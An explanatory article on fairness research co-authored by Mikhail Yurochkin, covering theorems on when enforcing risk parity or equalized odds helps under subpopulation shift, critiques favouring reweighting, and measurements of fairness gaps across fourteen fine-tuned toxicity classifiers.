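# Mikhail Yurochkin on fairness under distribution shift and fairness of language model classifiers

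## Yurochkin's fairness research and the terms it uses

Mikhail Yurochkin, a statistician and machine learning researcher, co-authored more than a dozen papers on algorithmic fairness between 2019 and 2024. This field studies how automated decisions come to treat people unequally and what can be done about it. Three of the papers concern unequal treatment of groups. One relies mainly on theorems, another on measurements of trained language models, and the latest on controlled experiments.

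### Career and fairness work

According to the researcher's personal page, Yurochkin completed a PhD in statistics at the University of Michigan in 2018 with a thesis on topic modelling, the statistical discovery of themes in text. Yurochkin then worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, eventually as a research manager leading a group on statistical methods for large language models. By November 2025 Yurochkin was a Staff AI Scientist at the Silicon Valley Lab of the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI launched the lab in May 2025 as an American base for its research on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build on.

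Yurochkin leads data mixing for pre-training there, choosing the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material from which a language model first learns. The work has since widened a little to include mid-training data, the more carefully chosen text that a model sees in a later phase. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models, the institute's K2 Team names Yurochkin as a lead for both kinds of data.

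Most of Yurochkin's fairness papers date from his years at IBM, and most have Yuekai Sun, a statistician at Michigan, as a co-author. The first in the series, *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019), proposed a way to train a model so that its performance holds steady when sensitive details of the input change, such as the gender or ethnicity of a job applicant. By 2022, Yurochkin and Sun had co-written eight more papers on individual fairness. These cover audits, rankings, statistical tests, corrections to finished models and ways to learn from data which people count as alike. The fairness papers outside this series are a workshop paper on discrimination in lending and a 2023 study of how practitioners see individual and group fairness in text classification.

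The three studies on groups are somewhat separate from this main line of research. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) ask whether a fairness requirement during training improves a model's performance on the population it will serve. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) ask how much fairness differs among language models fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) to detect toxic comments, and how it depends on model size, training data and chance. In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) study how a group's scarcity in the training data affects the way a model represents that group when it learns without labels.

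Yurochkin is not the first author of any of the three papers. Subha Maity of the University of Michigan led the first and the third, sharing equal credit for the first with Debarghya Mukherjee. Ioana Baldini of IBM Research led the toxicity study, the only one Sun did not co-author. The conclusions are therefore those of three teams and should not be read as one person's declared views on fairness.

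### When the population changes

Maity and colleagues set up their problem with the example of a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. For each past loan, the bank has features of the borrower, X (credit history, income, outstanding debts), a label Y that records whether the borrower defaulted, and a sensitive attribute A, such as gender or race. The bank trains a model on these records and then applies it to new people, who are the target population.

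In subpopulation shift, the proportion of each group, P(A), changes between training and use, while the distribution of data within each group, P(X, Y | A), stays the same.

An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Nine in ten of the bank's past loans went to a majority group and one in ten to a minority, and the model errs on 5% of majority loans and 20% of minority loans. Its error rate over the bank's own records is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If the bank then opens branches in towns where the two groups are equally common, the error rate there is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The model's error rate within each group is unchanged, but the overall rate rises because minority loans make up a larger share of the total.

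If a recession made people with the same income and credit history default more often, that would not be subpopulation shift, because the data within the groups would have changed. The condition that each group stays the same is rather hard to meet, even for the bank in the example. The bank chose its earlier minority borrowers by some rule, so they may not resemble the minority applicants at a new branch.

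Imbalanced data collection often produces such shifts. Maity and colleagues mention commercial systems that predict a person's gender from a photograph and fail more often on dark-skinned people, partly because most of the training images show light-skinned faces. They also mention image models that do badly on pictures from developing countries, which are scarce in the public datasets.

### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

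Researchers have proposed many definitions of a fair model, and most describe either group fairness or individual fairness. Group fairness requires a model's outputs or errors to be similar on average across groups. Individual fairness requires similar individuals to get similar outputs. Baldini and colleagues explain the difference with university admissions. Comparable acceptance rates across ethnicities satisfy group fairness, while individual fairness requires that two applicants with similar credentials but different backgrounds be both accepted or both rejected.

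The standard formal version of individual fairness comes from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. For a model h and every pair of people x₁ and x₂, it requires

d_y(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L · d_x(x₁, x₂).

Here d_x is the distance between two people in the respects that should matter for the decision, d_y is the distance between the outputs they receive, and L is a fixed number that limits how large d_y can be relative to d_x. If d_x is zero for two applicants, they must receive the same output.

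Almost all the difficulty lies in choosing d_x, because someone has to decide which differences ought to count. Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate this with résumé screening. An auditor takes the résumés of white applicants, replaces the names with ones more common among African Americans, and runs the screening system again. Under a good distance, the original and edited résumés are very close together, so a large change in the result shows unfair treatment. Many tasks have no agreed distance, and for years people dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason. Much of Yurochkin's work with Sun tries to solve this problem by learning the distance from data.

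Group fairness and individual fairness do not guarantee each other. A lender could approve 40% of applicants in each of two groups, but pick the most creditworthy in one group and choose at random in the other. The approval rates would match, but well-qualified applicants in the second group would still have good reason to complain. Conversely, a lender who treats equal records equally will approve the groups at different rates if their records differ. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun consider the first problem one of the most troubling defects of group fairness, though they grant that group criteria are easier to analyse statistically. Their objection also applies to the later studies of group fairness, including those Yurochkin co-wrote, because a model can score perfectly on a group measure and still treat particular people badly.

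### Statistical parity, equalized odds and balanced accuracy

A group criterion must specify which quantity should be equal across groups. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the model's output to be independent of the group. A filter that flags toxic comments must then flag the same share of comments in every group, whatever the comments contain.

Equalized odds, a criterion due to Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, takes the truth into account. It requires the output to be independent of the group once the true label is fixed. Toxic comments from either group should run the same chance of being caught, and benign comments the same chance of a false alarm. The first of these chances is the true positive rate (TPR), the second the false positive rate (FPR), and the equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences between groups:

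gap = max( |TPR₁ − TPR₀|, |FPR₁ − FPR₀| ).

Zero is perfectly fair by this measure.

Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic comments that mention religion and 70% of other toxic comments. It wrongly flags 18% of benign comments that mention religion and 4% of other benign comments. The true positive rates differ by 0.10 and the false positive rates by 0.14, so the gap is 0.14.

Baldini and colleagues take the larger difference, rather than the average that some researchers use (0.12 in the example), to emphasise the worse discrepancy. Both kinds of error do damage, since people who read abuse that the filter missed may feel threatened, and people whose harmless comments disappear may see it as censorship, which is especially bad if it reduces the presence of minority voices. However, readers can't tell from 0.14 alone which of the two rates produced it, or that this filter is the stricter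 one on religion in both respects.

The example groups comments by what they mention. Baldini and colleagues group their texts the same way because they have no information about who wrote them. A small gap here means that mentioning a topic has little effect on the filter's error rates, which is not quite the same as treating religious and non-religious writers equally.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds but violate statistical parity. Suppose 30% of comments about religion are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments. A filter that makes no errors would flag those same percentages. Its equalized odds gap would be zero, but its statistical parity gap would be 0.20. Equalized odds seems more sensible for toxicity detection because a filter that makes no errors always satisfies it.

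Researchers usually report fairness measures alongside a measure of overall performance, and plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 5 comments in 100 are toxic, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the positive and negative classes, so this filter gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than random guessing. Baldini and colleagues use balanced accuracy mainly because one of their two datasets has this kind of imbalance.

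Balanced accuracy still cannot replace a fairness measure. The invented filter reaches (80% + 82%) / 2 = 81% on comments about religion and (70% + 96%) / 2 = 83% on the others. These figures are close even though the filter makes quite different mistakes in the two groups, because its extra catches on comments about religion partly offset its extra false alarms there. Any criterion that compares only averages can miss such differences. This includes risk parity, which requires equal average loss in every group and is the starting point for Maity and colleagues' work on changing populations.

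### Harm in a representation and harm in a decision

The harms described so far come from decisions, such as refusing a loan or deleting a comment. In 2017, Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, distinguished this kind of harm, called allocation harm, from representation harm, which lies in how a system represents a group. Misclassifying a group's members more often than other people is an example of allocation harm.

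In machine learning, "representation" also means the vector, or list of numbers, that a model turns an input into before it makes a decision. Inputs that the model treats as alike get vectors that are close together. Maity and colleagues, in the study of scarce groups, use "representation harm" to mean that the vectors of one group move close to those of a similar group, which they can measure. They study contrastive learning, a method that needs no labels and trains a model to place similar inputs near each other.

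Suppose a job site trains such a model on résumés that include thousands from nurses and a handful from midwives, and the midwives' vectors end up almost identical to the nurses'. The model has lost what distinguishes midwives, even though nobody has yet missed out on a job. If an employer later searches for midwives and the system returns nurses, the midwives suffer an allocation harm.

This technical sense is narrower than Crawford's idea, which also covers demeaning stereotypes that readers and viewers see directly. It makes the harm easier to study, since harms of representation are otherwise diffuse and slow to appear. But whether closeness between vectors leads to worse decisions has to be tested. Baldini and colleagues look only at what the classifiers do, citing work by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others in which bias measured inside language representations did not correlate with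 bias measured in the finished application.

### What theorems, measurements and experiments can establish

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested cases, and it can specify exactly when a fairness requirement helps and when it does harm. But a proof cannot establish whether the bank's own applicants meet those assumptions. Checking that requires data on the target population, which the bank often lacks.

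Measurements of trained models describe those models on the datasets tested. They can refute a sweeping claim with one solid exception and show how large a difference is in practice, but they are weak evidence about causes. Two language models of different sizes usually also differ in architecture and training text, so if one is fairer, the comparison alone can't show why.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing, such as the number of training examples from one class, and keeps everything else fixed. If the outcome changes by more than chance would explain across repeated runs, the researcher has found a cause in that setting. The result might differ with other data or a less severe shortage of examples.

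Each of the three studies uses more than one method. Both of Maity's teams combine mathematics with experiments, in different proportions. Baldini and colleagues compare ready-made models and also fine-tune the same model from several random starting points, so only chance can explain the differences between the resulting versions.

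## When enforcing fairness helps on a different population: theorems and small tests

A bank whose model serves minority borrowers badly might require the model to have equal average loss on both groups during training, hoping that it will then do better in towns where the minority is more common. Maity and colleagues work out when it will. They count a fairness requirement as helpful if it lowers the average loss over the whole target population and harmful if it raises that loss, regardless of which group gains or loses. The first version of the study, *There is no trade-off* (Maity and colleagues, 2020), stressed the cases in which enforcing fairness improves accuracy, while the later version also proves that it can make overall performance worse.

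### Models as points and parity as a line

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.10 on the majority and 0.30 on the minority. Its risk profile is the pair (0.10, 0.30), which is a point on a plot with the majority's loss R₁ on one axis and the minority's loss R₀ on the other. The points for all the models the bank could train fill a region.

If the majority makes up a share p of the training data, a model's average loss on those data is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. Ordinary training minimizes this weighted sum over the region, so the problem is linear in R₁ and R₀ however complicated the models are. A different group mix changes the weights but not the region.

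Risk parity requires R₁ = R₀, so the models that satisfy it lie on the diagonal line through the origin. On this line, any weighted average of the two risks equals their shared value. Training under parity therefore picks the line's lowest point in the region, whatever the value of p.

All this depends on the assumption that each group's average loss is the same in the training and target populations for every model under consideration. This assumption is slightly weaker than subpopulation shift, which requires the whole distribution within each group to stay the same. Maity and colleagues point out that anyone who enforces parity during training already relies on it, because otherwise equal losses in training might not carry over to the target population.

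### The threshold at which parity starts to harm

Let q be the majority's share of the target population and R_F the common loss under parity. The unconstrained classifier has an average loss of qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀ there, and the parity classifier has R_F. The difference is

[qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀] − R_F = (R₀ − R_F) − q(R₀ − R₁).

When the minority has the higher loss, this is zero or negative, meaning that parity brings no gain, exactly when

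q ≥ (R₀ − R_F) / (R₀ − R₁).

That is the full content of Theorem 3.2. If the losses are 0.10 and 0.30, as above, and parity gives both groups a loss of 0.16, the threshold is a majority share of 0.14 / 0.20 = 70%. When the majority makes up half of the target population, parity lowers the average loss from the unconstrained classifier's 0.20 to 0.16. When it makes up 90%, parity raises the average loss from 0.12 to 0.16.

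The threshold cannot exceed the majority's share of the training data, because the unconstrained classifier is by definition the best one for the training mix. So parity can lower the average loss only if the minority's share is sufficiently larger in use than it was in training. If parity made both groups worse off, for instance by giving each a loss of 0.32, the threshold would be negative and parity would raise the average loss at every mix.

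"Harm" here means a higher average loss. Even with a 90% majority, enforcing parity cuts the minority's loss from 0.30 to 0.16, and a bank might well think that worth a higher average loss.

Maity and colleagues also simulated the effect, training on data with a 20% minority and varying the minority's share in the target population. Below a certain share, the fairness constraint reduced accuracy, as the theorem predicts. They enforced statistical parity rather than risk parity, so the simulation illustrates the pattern but doesn't test the formula.

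### When fair training recovers the best classifier

Theorem 4.3 gives conditions under which fair training on skewed data produces the best classifier for the target population, not just a better one. It also covers conditional risk parity, which requires equal average loss across groups among cases that share another attribute. If that attribute is the true label and the loss counts errors, conditional risk parity is equalized odds, and the risk profile has one entry for each combination of group and label.

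P* is the list of shares in the target population, P̃ is the list of shares in the training data, and F is the set of fair profiles. The shift P̃ − P* splits into a part perpendicular to F and a part along F. The perpendicular part, however large, adds nothing to the training loss of any fair model. For example, if two groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.5 each in the target, the shift is (0.4, −0.4). This adds 0.4c − 0.4c = 0 to the training loss of a fair model with profile (c, c). Only the part along F can change which fair model has the lowest training loss, because it may raise one fair model's loss more than another's.

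The theorem says that fair training recovers the best target profile R* if and only if

Π_F(P* − P̃) − P* ∈ N(R*) + F^⊥.

Π_F keeps only the part of the shift along F, which the constraint does not cancel. N(R*), the normal cone, contains the negative of every set of weights for which R* has the lowest average loss in the region, and F^⊥ contains the directions perpendicular to F. The condition requires R* to still be best after the uncancelled part of the shift is added to the target shares, up to adjustments that affect no fair model. This may hold when the uncancelled part is small but not when it is large.

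The theorem requires the region of profiles to be convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A profile that no small step improves is then the best overall, and the proof can use the standard optimality conditions. Convexity is a mild assumption mathematically, because choosing between two models with a weighted coin gives any profile on the segment between them, although two identical applicants might then receive different answers.

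A much stronger assumption is that the best classifier in the target population is itself fair. If so, Corollary 4.4 guarantees that enforcing fairness in training recovers that classifier whenever the shift is entirely perpendicular to F. For risk parity, the shift is always perpendicular, because the group shares sum to one in both populations and their differences therefore sum to zero. Enforcing risk parity thus recovers the best classifier from training data with any group mix.

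This is consistent with Theorem 3.2, where parity did harm at a 90% majority, because the premise fails in that case. The unconstrained classifier averages 0.12 there and the best fair one 0.16, so the best target classifier cannot be fair. Suppose instead that the majority group makes up half of the target population and no available model averages less than 0.16 on it. The parity classifier is then the best one for that target, and training under parity finds it whether the majority made up 60% or 99% of the training data. The guarantee holds for any training mix, but only for target mixes at which a fair model is best. If the region has a smooth edge, each profile on the edge is best for just one mix, so the premise is very restrictive for risk parity.

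For equalized odds, Maity and colleagues construct a case where the best target classifier is fair, but fair training still does worse than unconstrained training. The corollary rules this out if the shares of positive and negative labels are the same in training and in the target, even if the mix of groups within each label changes.

The study's own example of under-representation, in which some positive cases from the disadvantaged group drop out of the training data, does not meet this condition. Suppose each combination of group and label starts with 25% of the data, and half of the disadvantaged group's positives are then removed. Positives fall from 50% of the data to about 43% (37.5 parts out of 87.5). The study uses the example to show that data within each group and label can stay the same when the overall proportions change. Recovery is still possible here, but proving it requires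 the full theorem or a different argument.

### Tests on rebalanced data

The remaining experiments all enforce equalized odds. Maity and colleagues trained both classifiers with the same algorithm, which combines many logistic regressions, and gave the baseline a constraint so loose that it had no effect. Both classifiers therefore come from the same class of models.

In the main simulation, the target population had equal numbers in each combination of two groups and two labels. In the training data, the minority group made up 2% to 50% of the examples with each label. Over 100 runs, the fair classifier's accuracy on the target hardly changed as that share varied. It was more accurate than the baseline until the share reached 50%, where there is no shift and the two were equally accurate. At 2%, the baseline misclassified one entire minority subgroup and scored close to 75%. On test data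 with the same skew as the training data, the baseline could do better when the minority's share was 20% or less.

The two real datasets were COMPAS, on whether criminal defendants reoffend, and Adult, on whether people earn more than $50,000. COMPAS had four groups, defined by gender and race. The team split the data at random 100 times and tested each classifier on the original mix and on a rebalanced set with equal groups.

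| Dataset and test set | Fair classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, rebalanced | 0.652 | 0.634 |
| COMPAS, original mix | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| Adult, rebalanced | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Adult, original mix | 0.843 | 0.847 |

The effects are in the predicted direction in all four rows, but they are small. On Adult, the gain of 0.4 percentage points is about as large as the spread the team reports across runs.

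The team also created the rebalanced sets by resampling the test data, rather than drawing them from observed populations. The resampling kept the label shares fixed, so the data within each group and the label shares met the theorem's conditions by construction. The remaining premise, that the best target classifier is fair, requires the extra assumption that labels are about equally noisy in every group. These results show that the mathematical result still holds with finite data and an ordinary algorithm.

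### Missing positives and wrong labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, had already shown that a fairness constraint can correct for certain defects in training data. They study equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates across groups. In their model, the best classifier has the same error rate η in both groups and labels the same fraction of each group positive. The training data are biased because each positive example from the disadvantaged group is kept only with probability β.

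Suppose η and β are both one third. Among the disadvantaged people whom the best classifier would accept, two thirds are truly positive and one third negative. After the loss of two thirds of the positives, negatives outnumber positives by three to two, and unconstrained training rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity blocks this, because rejecting everyone in one group would mean rejecting everyone in the other, where the data are sound and the mistake is expensive. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, the constraint recovers the best classifier when

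(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

This holds for every β above zero if the group makes up less than half of the population and η is below one third. Equalized odds succeeds under the same inequality. So the missing positives in Maity and colleagues' example change the label shares but don't necessarily prevent recovery.

Blum and Stangl also allow wrong labels, where some of the disadvantaged group's positives are recorded as negatives. Enforcing equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier in this case, but enforcing equalized odds fails to. The theorems by Maity's team don't cover such mislabelling, because it changes a model's measured loss within a group and they assume that loss stays the same. But their theorems give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and they apply beyond yes-or-no decisions.

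Both results require the best classifier to be fair, which Blum and Stangl ensure by assuming that positives are equally common in the two groups. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) extend the analysis beyond this stylised set-up to any data distribution and any class of models, but they still require the best classifier to be fair and also require it to satisfy a robustness condition.

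### Is the baseline the problem?

When the target mix is known, the bank can correct for it more directly than with a fairness constraint by giving minority loans more weight in training until the group weights match the target. With unlimited data, this yields the best target classifier by definition, so no fair classifier can beat it. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that apparent gains from fairness can arise because researchers compare against a baseline trained for the wrong group mix. The constraint happens to push the model towards the target, and researchers credit fairness for a correction that reweighting could have made.

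Full reweighting has a cost when the minority sample is small, since a few people then carry much of the weight and their peculiarities sway the model. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) shows the tension in a simple linear regression. The systematic error is smallest when the weights match the target shares, and the random error is smallest when they match the training shares. Asiaee and Aryan derive a similar bound for a minority weight λ:

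C_bias(λ − π_target)² + C_var(λ²/n_min + (1 − λ)²/n_maj).

Here π_target is the minority's target share, n_min and n_maj are the numbers of training examples, and the two constants depend on the problem. The bound is lowest at

λ* = (1 − γ)π_target + γπ_training,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If the minority makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the target, and γ is 0.25, the best weight is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. γ is larger when the minority sample is small or when the groups need similar models, and it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. In practice one can choose it by cross-validation, trying several values on data held out from training.

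Asiaee and Aryan tested this on Adult and COMPAS with a balanced target. When the minority made up 10% of the training data, shrinkage raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% on Adult and from 65.2% to 66.8% on COMPAS. Adding a fairness constraint to the corrected model then lowered accuracy on Adult from 83.1% to 78.5%. On COMPAS, with a 30% minority in training, it lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 62.1%.

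They demonstrate the illusion directly with 1,000 people from Adult, 5% of them women, and a target population that is half women. The fair model scored 76.2% against 74.8% for the uncorrected baseline, an apparent gain of 1.4 points, but it scored 1.3 points below shrinkage, which reached 77.5%. The 74.8% is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, where the uncorrected baseline reached 82.3%, also with 1,000 people from Adult but only 1% women. In their main Adult results, the fair model trails the uncorrected baseline by about four points, so those results don't show the illusory gain.

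These experiments also enforce statistical parity, which even an error-free classifier violates when the true rates differ between groups, so we should expect a sizeable loss of accuracy. Maity and colleagues enforced equalized odds instead. Nobody in this exchange has rerun their COMPAS test against a reweighted baseline, but the logic of the objection is sound. Reweighting gained 1.6 points on COMPAS, so much of the 1.8-point advantage of enforcing fairness there would plausibly disappear against such a baseline, though the two set-ups differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

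Reweighting requires the target shares, which Asiaee and Aryan list among their assumptions, while training with a constraint does not. In the running example, parity gives a loss of 0.16 at any mix, whereas the unconstrained classifier's loss could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. Whether parity improves on the unconstrained classifier still depends on the shares, because it helps only if the majority's share is below 70%. Parity is a reasonable choice for a bank that is confident the share will be below 70% but doesn't know whether it will be 40% or 60%. Another option when the mix is uncertain is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, which requires neither known shares nor equal losses.

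### Individual fairness under covariate shift

A year later, three of the same researchers studied the same question for individual fairness instead of group fairness. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, consider covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the expected label for a given input does not. For instance, the bank's new applicants might have lower incomes, while people with the same record default as often as before.

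Their method adds a penalty to training when similar inputs get different outputs. Let S(f) measure how far a model f does this, let t be the strength of the penalty, and let f₀ be the true relation between inputs and expected labels. The main theorem bounds the error in the target population:

target error ≤ C₁(training error + t · S(f)) + C₂ · S(f₀).

The bound is small if the model fits the training data, the model treats similar inputs alike, and similar inputs have similar correct answers. The last condition serves the same purpose as the earlier study's assumption that the best classifier is fair. It is plausible when the task is to infer someone's occupation from a biography, since changing "he" to "she" doesn't change the job. It would fail for loans if people with equal records but different backgrounds defaulted at different rates. This version of the method uses unlabelled examples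 from the target population, but a variant works without them and covers every population within a fixed distance of the training data.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested four individual fairness methods on biographies and toxic comments. For biographies, they took the accuracy for the gender with the lower accuracy in each occupation, then averaged over occupations. The baseline scored 77.9%. SenSeI, a method by Yurochkin and Sun that penalises the largest change in output among similar inputs, scored 80.2% with no loss of balanced accuracy. Two other methods did about as well. The fourth, the only one that used unlabelled target data, scored 77.6%, slightly below the baseline.

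On toxic comments, the measure was the share of harmless comments that the classifier did not flag, averaged equally over groups defined by human annotations. SenSeI raised it from 79.4% to 83.5%, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%. A classifier can improve on this measure by flagging fewer comments, so part of the gain may have come with more missed abuse. This risk is clearer with the method that used unlabelled data, which reached 87.0% on the measure but only 70.5% balanced accuracy.

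## How fairness varies among toxicity classifiers: measurements of fourteen language models

The theorems about parity compare a classifier trained under a fairness requirement with one trained without it. Baldini and colleagues measured how much fairness already varies among ordinary toxicity classifiers, whose developers look only at accuracy. They fine-tuned fourteen language models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to DeBERTa-large with 400 million. These models are now small and old, so their individual scores are mostly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that accuracy and fairness are only loosely connected.

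### Two datasets and three kinds of mention

The larger dataset, Jigsaw, has 1.44 million training comments from discussions of news articles, and about 8% of its comments are toxic. The smaller one, HateXplain, has 15,383 training posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab. Its annotators distinguished hate speech from merely offensive posts, but Baldini's team merged the two into one toxic class. The team trained each model for one to three passes over the data and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out texts, as a developer not considering fairness would.

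The team compared texts that mention religion, race or gender with texts that don't, so a Muslim's comment about football counts as "no religion" unless it mentions religion. In the Jigsaw dataset, "gender" also includes sexual orientation.

Missed abuse and false alarms in comments about religion may well harm the same community. A filter that is stricter about these comments protects believers from abuse but also makes it harder for them to talk about their faith.

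### Similar accuracy, different fairness

On Jigsaw, all the models were about 95% accurate, compared with 92% for a filter that never flags anything. Their equalized odds gaps still differed by up to 0.10, and by up to 0.15 on HateXplain.

A model's gap depends heavily on the random seed used in fine-tuning, a number that fixes the order in which the model sees the training texts and the starting values of its last layers, which decide whether a text is toxic. The team trained each model with eleven seeds. On Jigsaw, changing the seed moved a model's gap by up to 0.05. On HateXplain, several models moved by 0.15 or more on religion. DeBERTa-large kept a balanced accuracy of 0.79 to 0.80 while its gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A single training run could therefore have produced one of the fairest classifiers in the study or one of the least fair, and no one could have told which from its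 accuracy. This range of 0.19 within one model is wider than the 0.15 between different models, so a ranking based on single runs means very little.

Model size explains only a little of the variation. Across the runs, its correlation with the gap was −0.357 on Jigsaw and −0.188 on HateXplain, so larger models tended to have smaller gaps and were slightly fairer. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variance that a linear relationship with size accounts for, which is 13% on Jigsaw and 3.5% on HateXplain. Emily Bender and colleagues had suggested that larger models might be more biased because they learn from huge amounts of uncurated text. These results are weak evidence of the opposite. The p-values (0.000005 and 0.017) make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match a calculation that treats about 150 runs as independent, but the runs come from only fourteen models.

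The best model was sometimes large and sometimes small. For religion, ELECTRA-large, with 335 million parameters, had the best combination of accuracy and fairness on Jigsaw, while DistilBERT, with 66 million, did best on HateXplain.

To study the effect of dataset size, the team trained the models on growing portions of each dataset and averaged the results over the seeds. On Jigsaw, the gap generally kept narrowing after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who stops collecting comments once accuracy stops improving may miss further gains in fairness. On HateXplain, accuracy never levelled off and the gap went up and down without a clear trend. HateXplain is only about 1% of the size of Jigsaw, which may be too small for stable training.

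### Why the seed matters so much

Later work has separated the two things that a seed controls, the starting weights and the order of the data. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks on census records and on features of celebrity photographs. In one set of 50 runs they fixed the data order and varied the starting weights, and in another they did the reverse. They measured fairness by the average of the two differences in equalized odds, rather than the larger one.

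In the main task, predicting whether Californians earn more than $50,000, the changes in the gaps from one pass to the next depended almost entirely on the order of the data. The average correlation between runs' gaps was 0.94 when the runs shared an order and 0.04 when they shared only the starting weights.

High-earning women, the smallest combination of group and label, were almost twice as likely as any other combination to have their prediction change late in training. The examples a model saw last had the most influence on its fairness gap. After 1,000 differently trained versions went through one more pass over the data in the same order, their gaps became similar. Ending that pass with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as much as established correction methods do. Ending it with unequal numbers widened the gap and left overall performance almost unchanged,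 so a dishonest developer could use data order to make a model less fair.

Data order probably explains much of the seed effect in the toxicity study, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. Religion comes up in 3.5% of Jigsaw's training comments and 26% of HateXplain's, yet the seed mattered more on HateXplain. The number of texts that mention religion may matter more than their share, since HateXplain has 3,924 such posts and Jigsaw has over 50,000 such comments.

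Ganesh and colleagues also propose a check that takes less compute: measuring the gap after each of the last 50 passes of one run instead of training 50 times. But their networks trained for 300 passes. Fine-tuning a language model takes only one to three, which is too few to compare, so a developer still needs to train with several seeds.

### Correcting the outputs of a finished model

Baldini's team also tested three post-processing methods, which change a model's outputs without retraining it. All three run on an ordinary laptop in seconds or minutes.

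The oldest comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It uses only the filter's original decision and the group. As Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) explain in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, it sets four probabilities, one for each combination of decision and group. Let p₁ be the chance that a flagged comment in a group stays flagged, and p₀ the chance that an unflagged one becomes flagged. The group's new true positive rate is then

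p₁ · TPR + p₀ · (1 − TPR),

and the false positive rate changes in the same way. A linear programme finds the probabilities that make both rates equal across groups at the lowest cost in errors.

The invented filter from earlier catches 80% of toxic comments on religion and 70% of the others, with false positive rates of 18% and 4%. For the best balanced accuracy, the method would unflag a random 7.6% of the flagged comments on religion and flag a random 13.2% of the unflagged others. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 74% and a false positive rate of about 17%. This closes the gap but quadruples the false positive rate for comments that don't mention religion, because random changes add no information about which comments are toxic. If fewer than about 18% of all comments were toxic, a programme that minimised the overall error rate would flag nothing, which also satisfies equalized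 odds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a finished model can be far worse than building the requirement into training.

The second method, the Fair Score Transformer of Dennis Wei and colleagues, adjusts the model's score, its estimated probability that a text is toxic. The first setting, ε, limits the difference between the groups' average scores, separately for toxic and benign texts. The method searches for new scores that stay within this limit and differ as little as possible from the old ones. The second setting, t, is the score above which the filter flags a text.

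The second setting matters because equal averages do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose every benign text in one group scores 0.3, while in another group 30% score 1 and the rest score 0. Both groups average 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 gives them false positive rates of 0% and 30%. The team therefore fitted the method on one part of the development data and tried many pairs of ε and t on another part. They kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both balanced accuracy and fairness.

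The third method moves only the threshold and leaves the scores unchanged. This changes the gap only because scores are distributed differently across groups.

On Jigsaw, the label changes reduced the gap at some cost in accuracy, and the Fair Score Transformer offered a choice of compromises, some of them nearly free. Moving the threshold gave fewer options. The Fair Score Transformer had these effects on the equalized odds gaps of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model:

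| Comments that mention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Religion (any) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Race (any) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Gender (any) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The team applied the correction only to the three broad groups. The gap for Jewish mentions didn't change, but it was already small. The gap for LGBT mentions is more worrying, since it stayed at 0.15 while the gap for gender as a whole halved. A platform that checked only the broad group would think it had solved the problem and miss that the gap for LGBT mentions hadn't narrowed.

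Fairness was harder to improve on HateXplain. The label changes still reduced the gap substantially, but in some cases they lowered balanced accuracy by more than six points. The Fair Score Transformer achieved less, and some of its gains on the development data disappeared on the test data, though BERT's remained. Moving the threshold did not help. Only 481 development posts mention religion, and these were split again for fitting and checking, so it's not surprising that some settings worked only on those posts.

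### Weaknesses of the measurements

Comparisons between the fourteen models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture, pre-training text and training procedure. The comparisons across seeds and amounts of data are less confounded.

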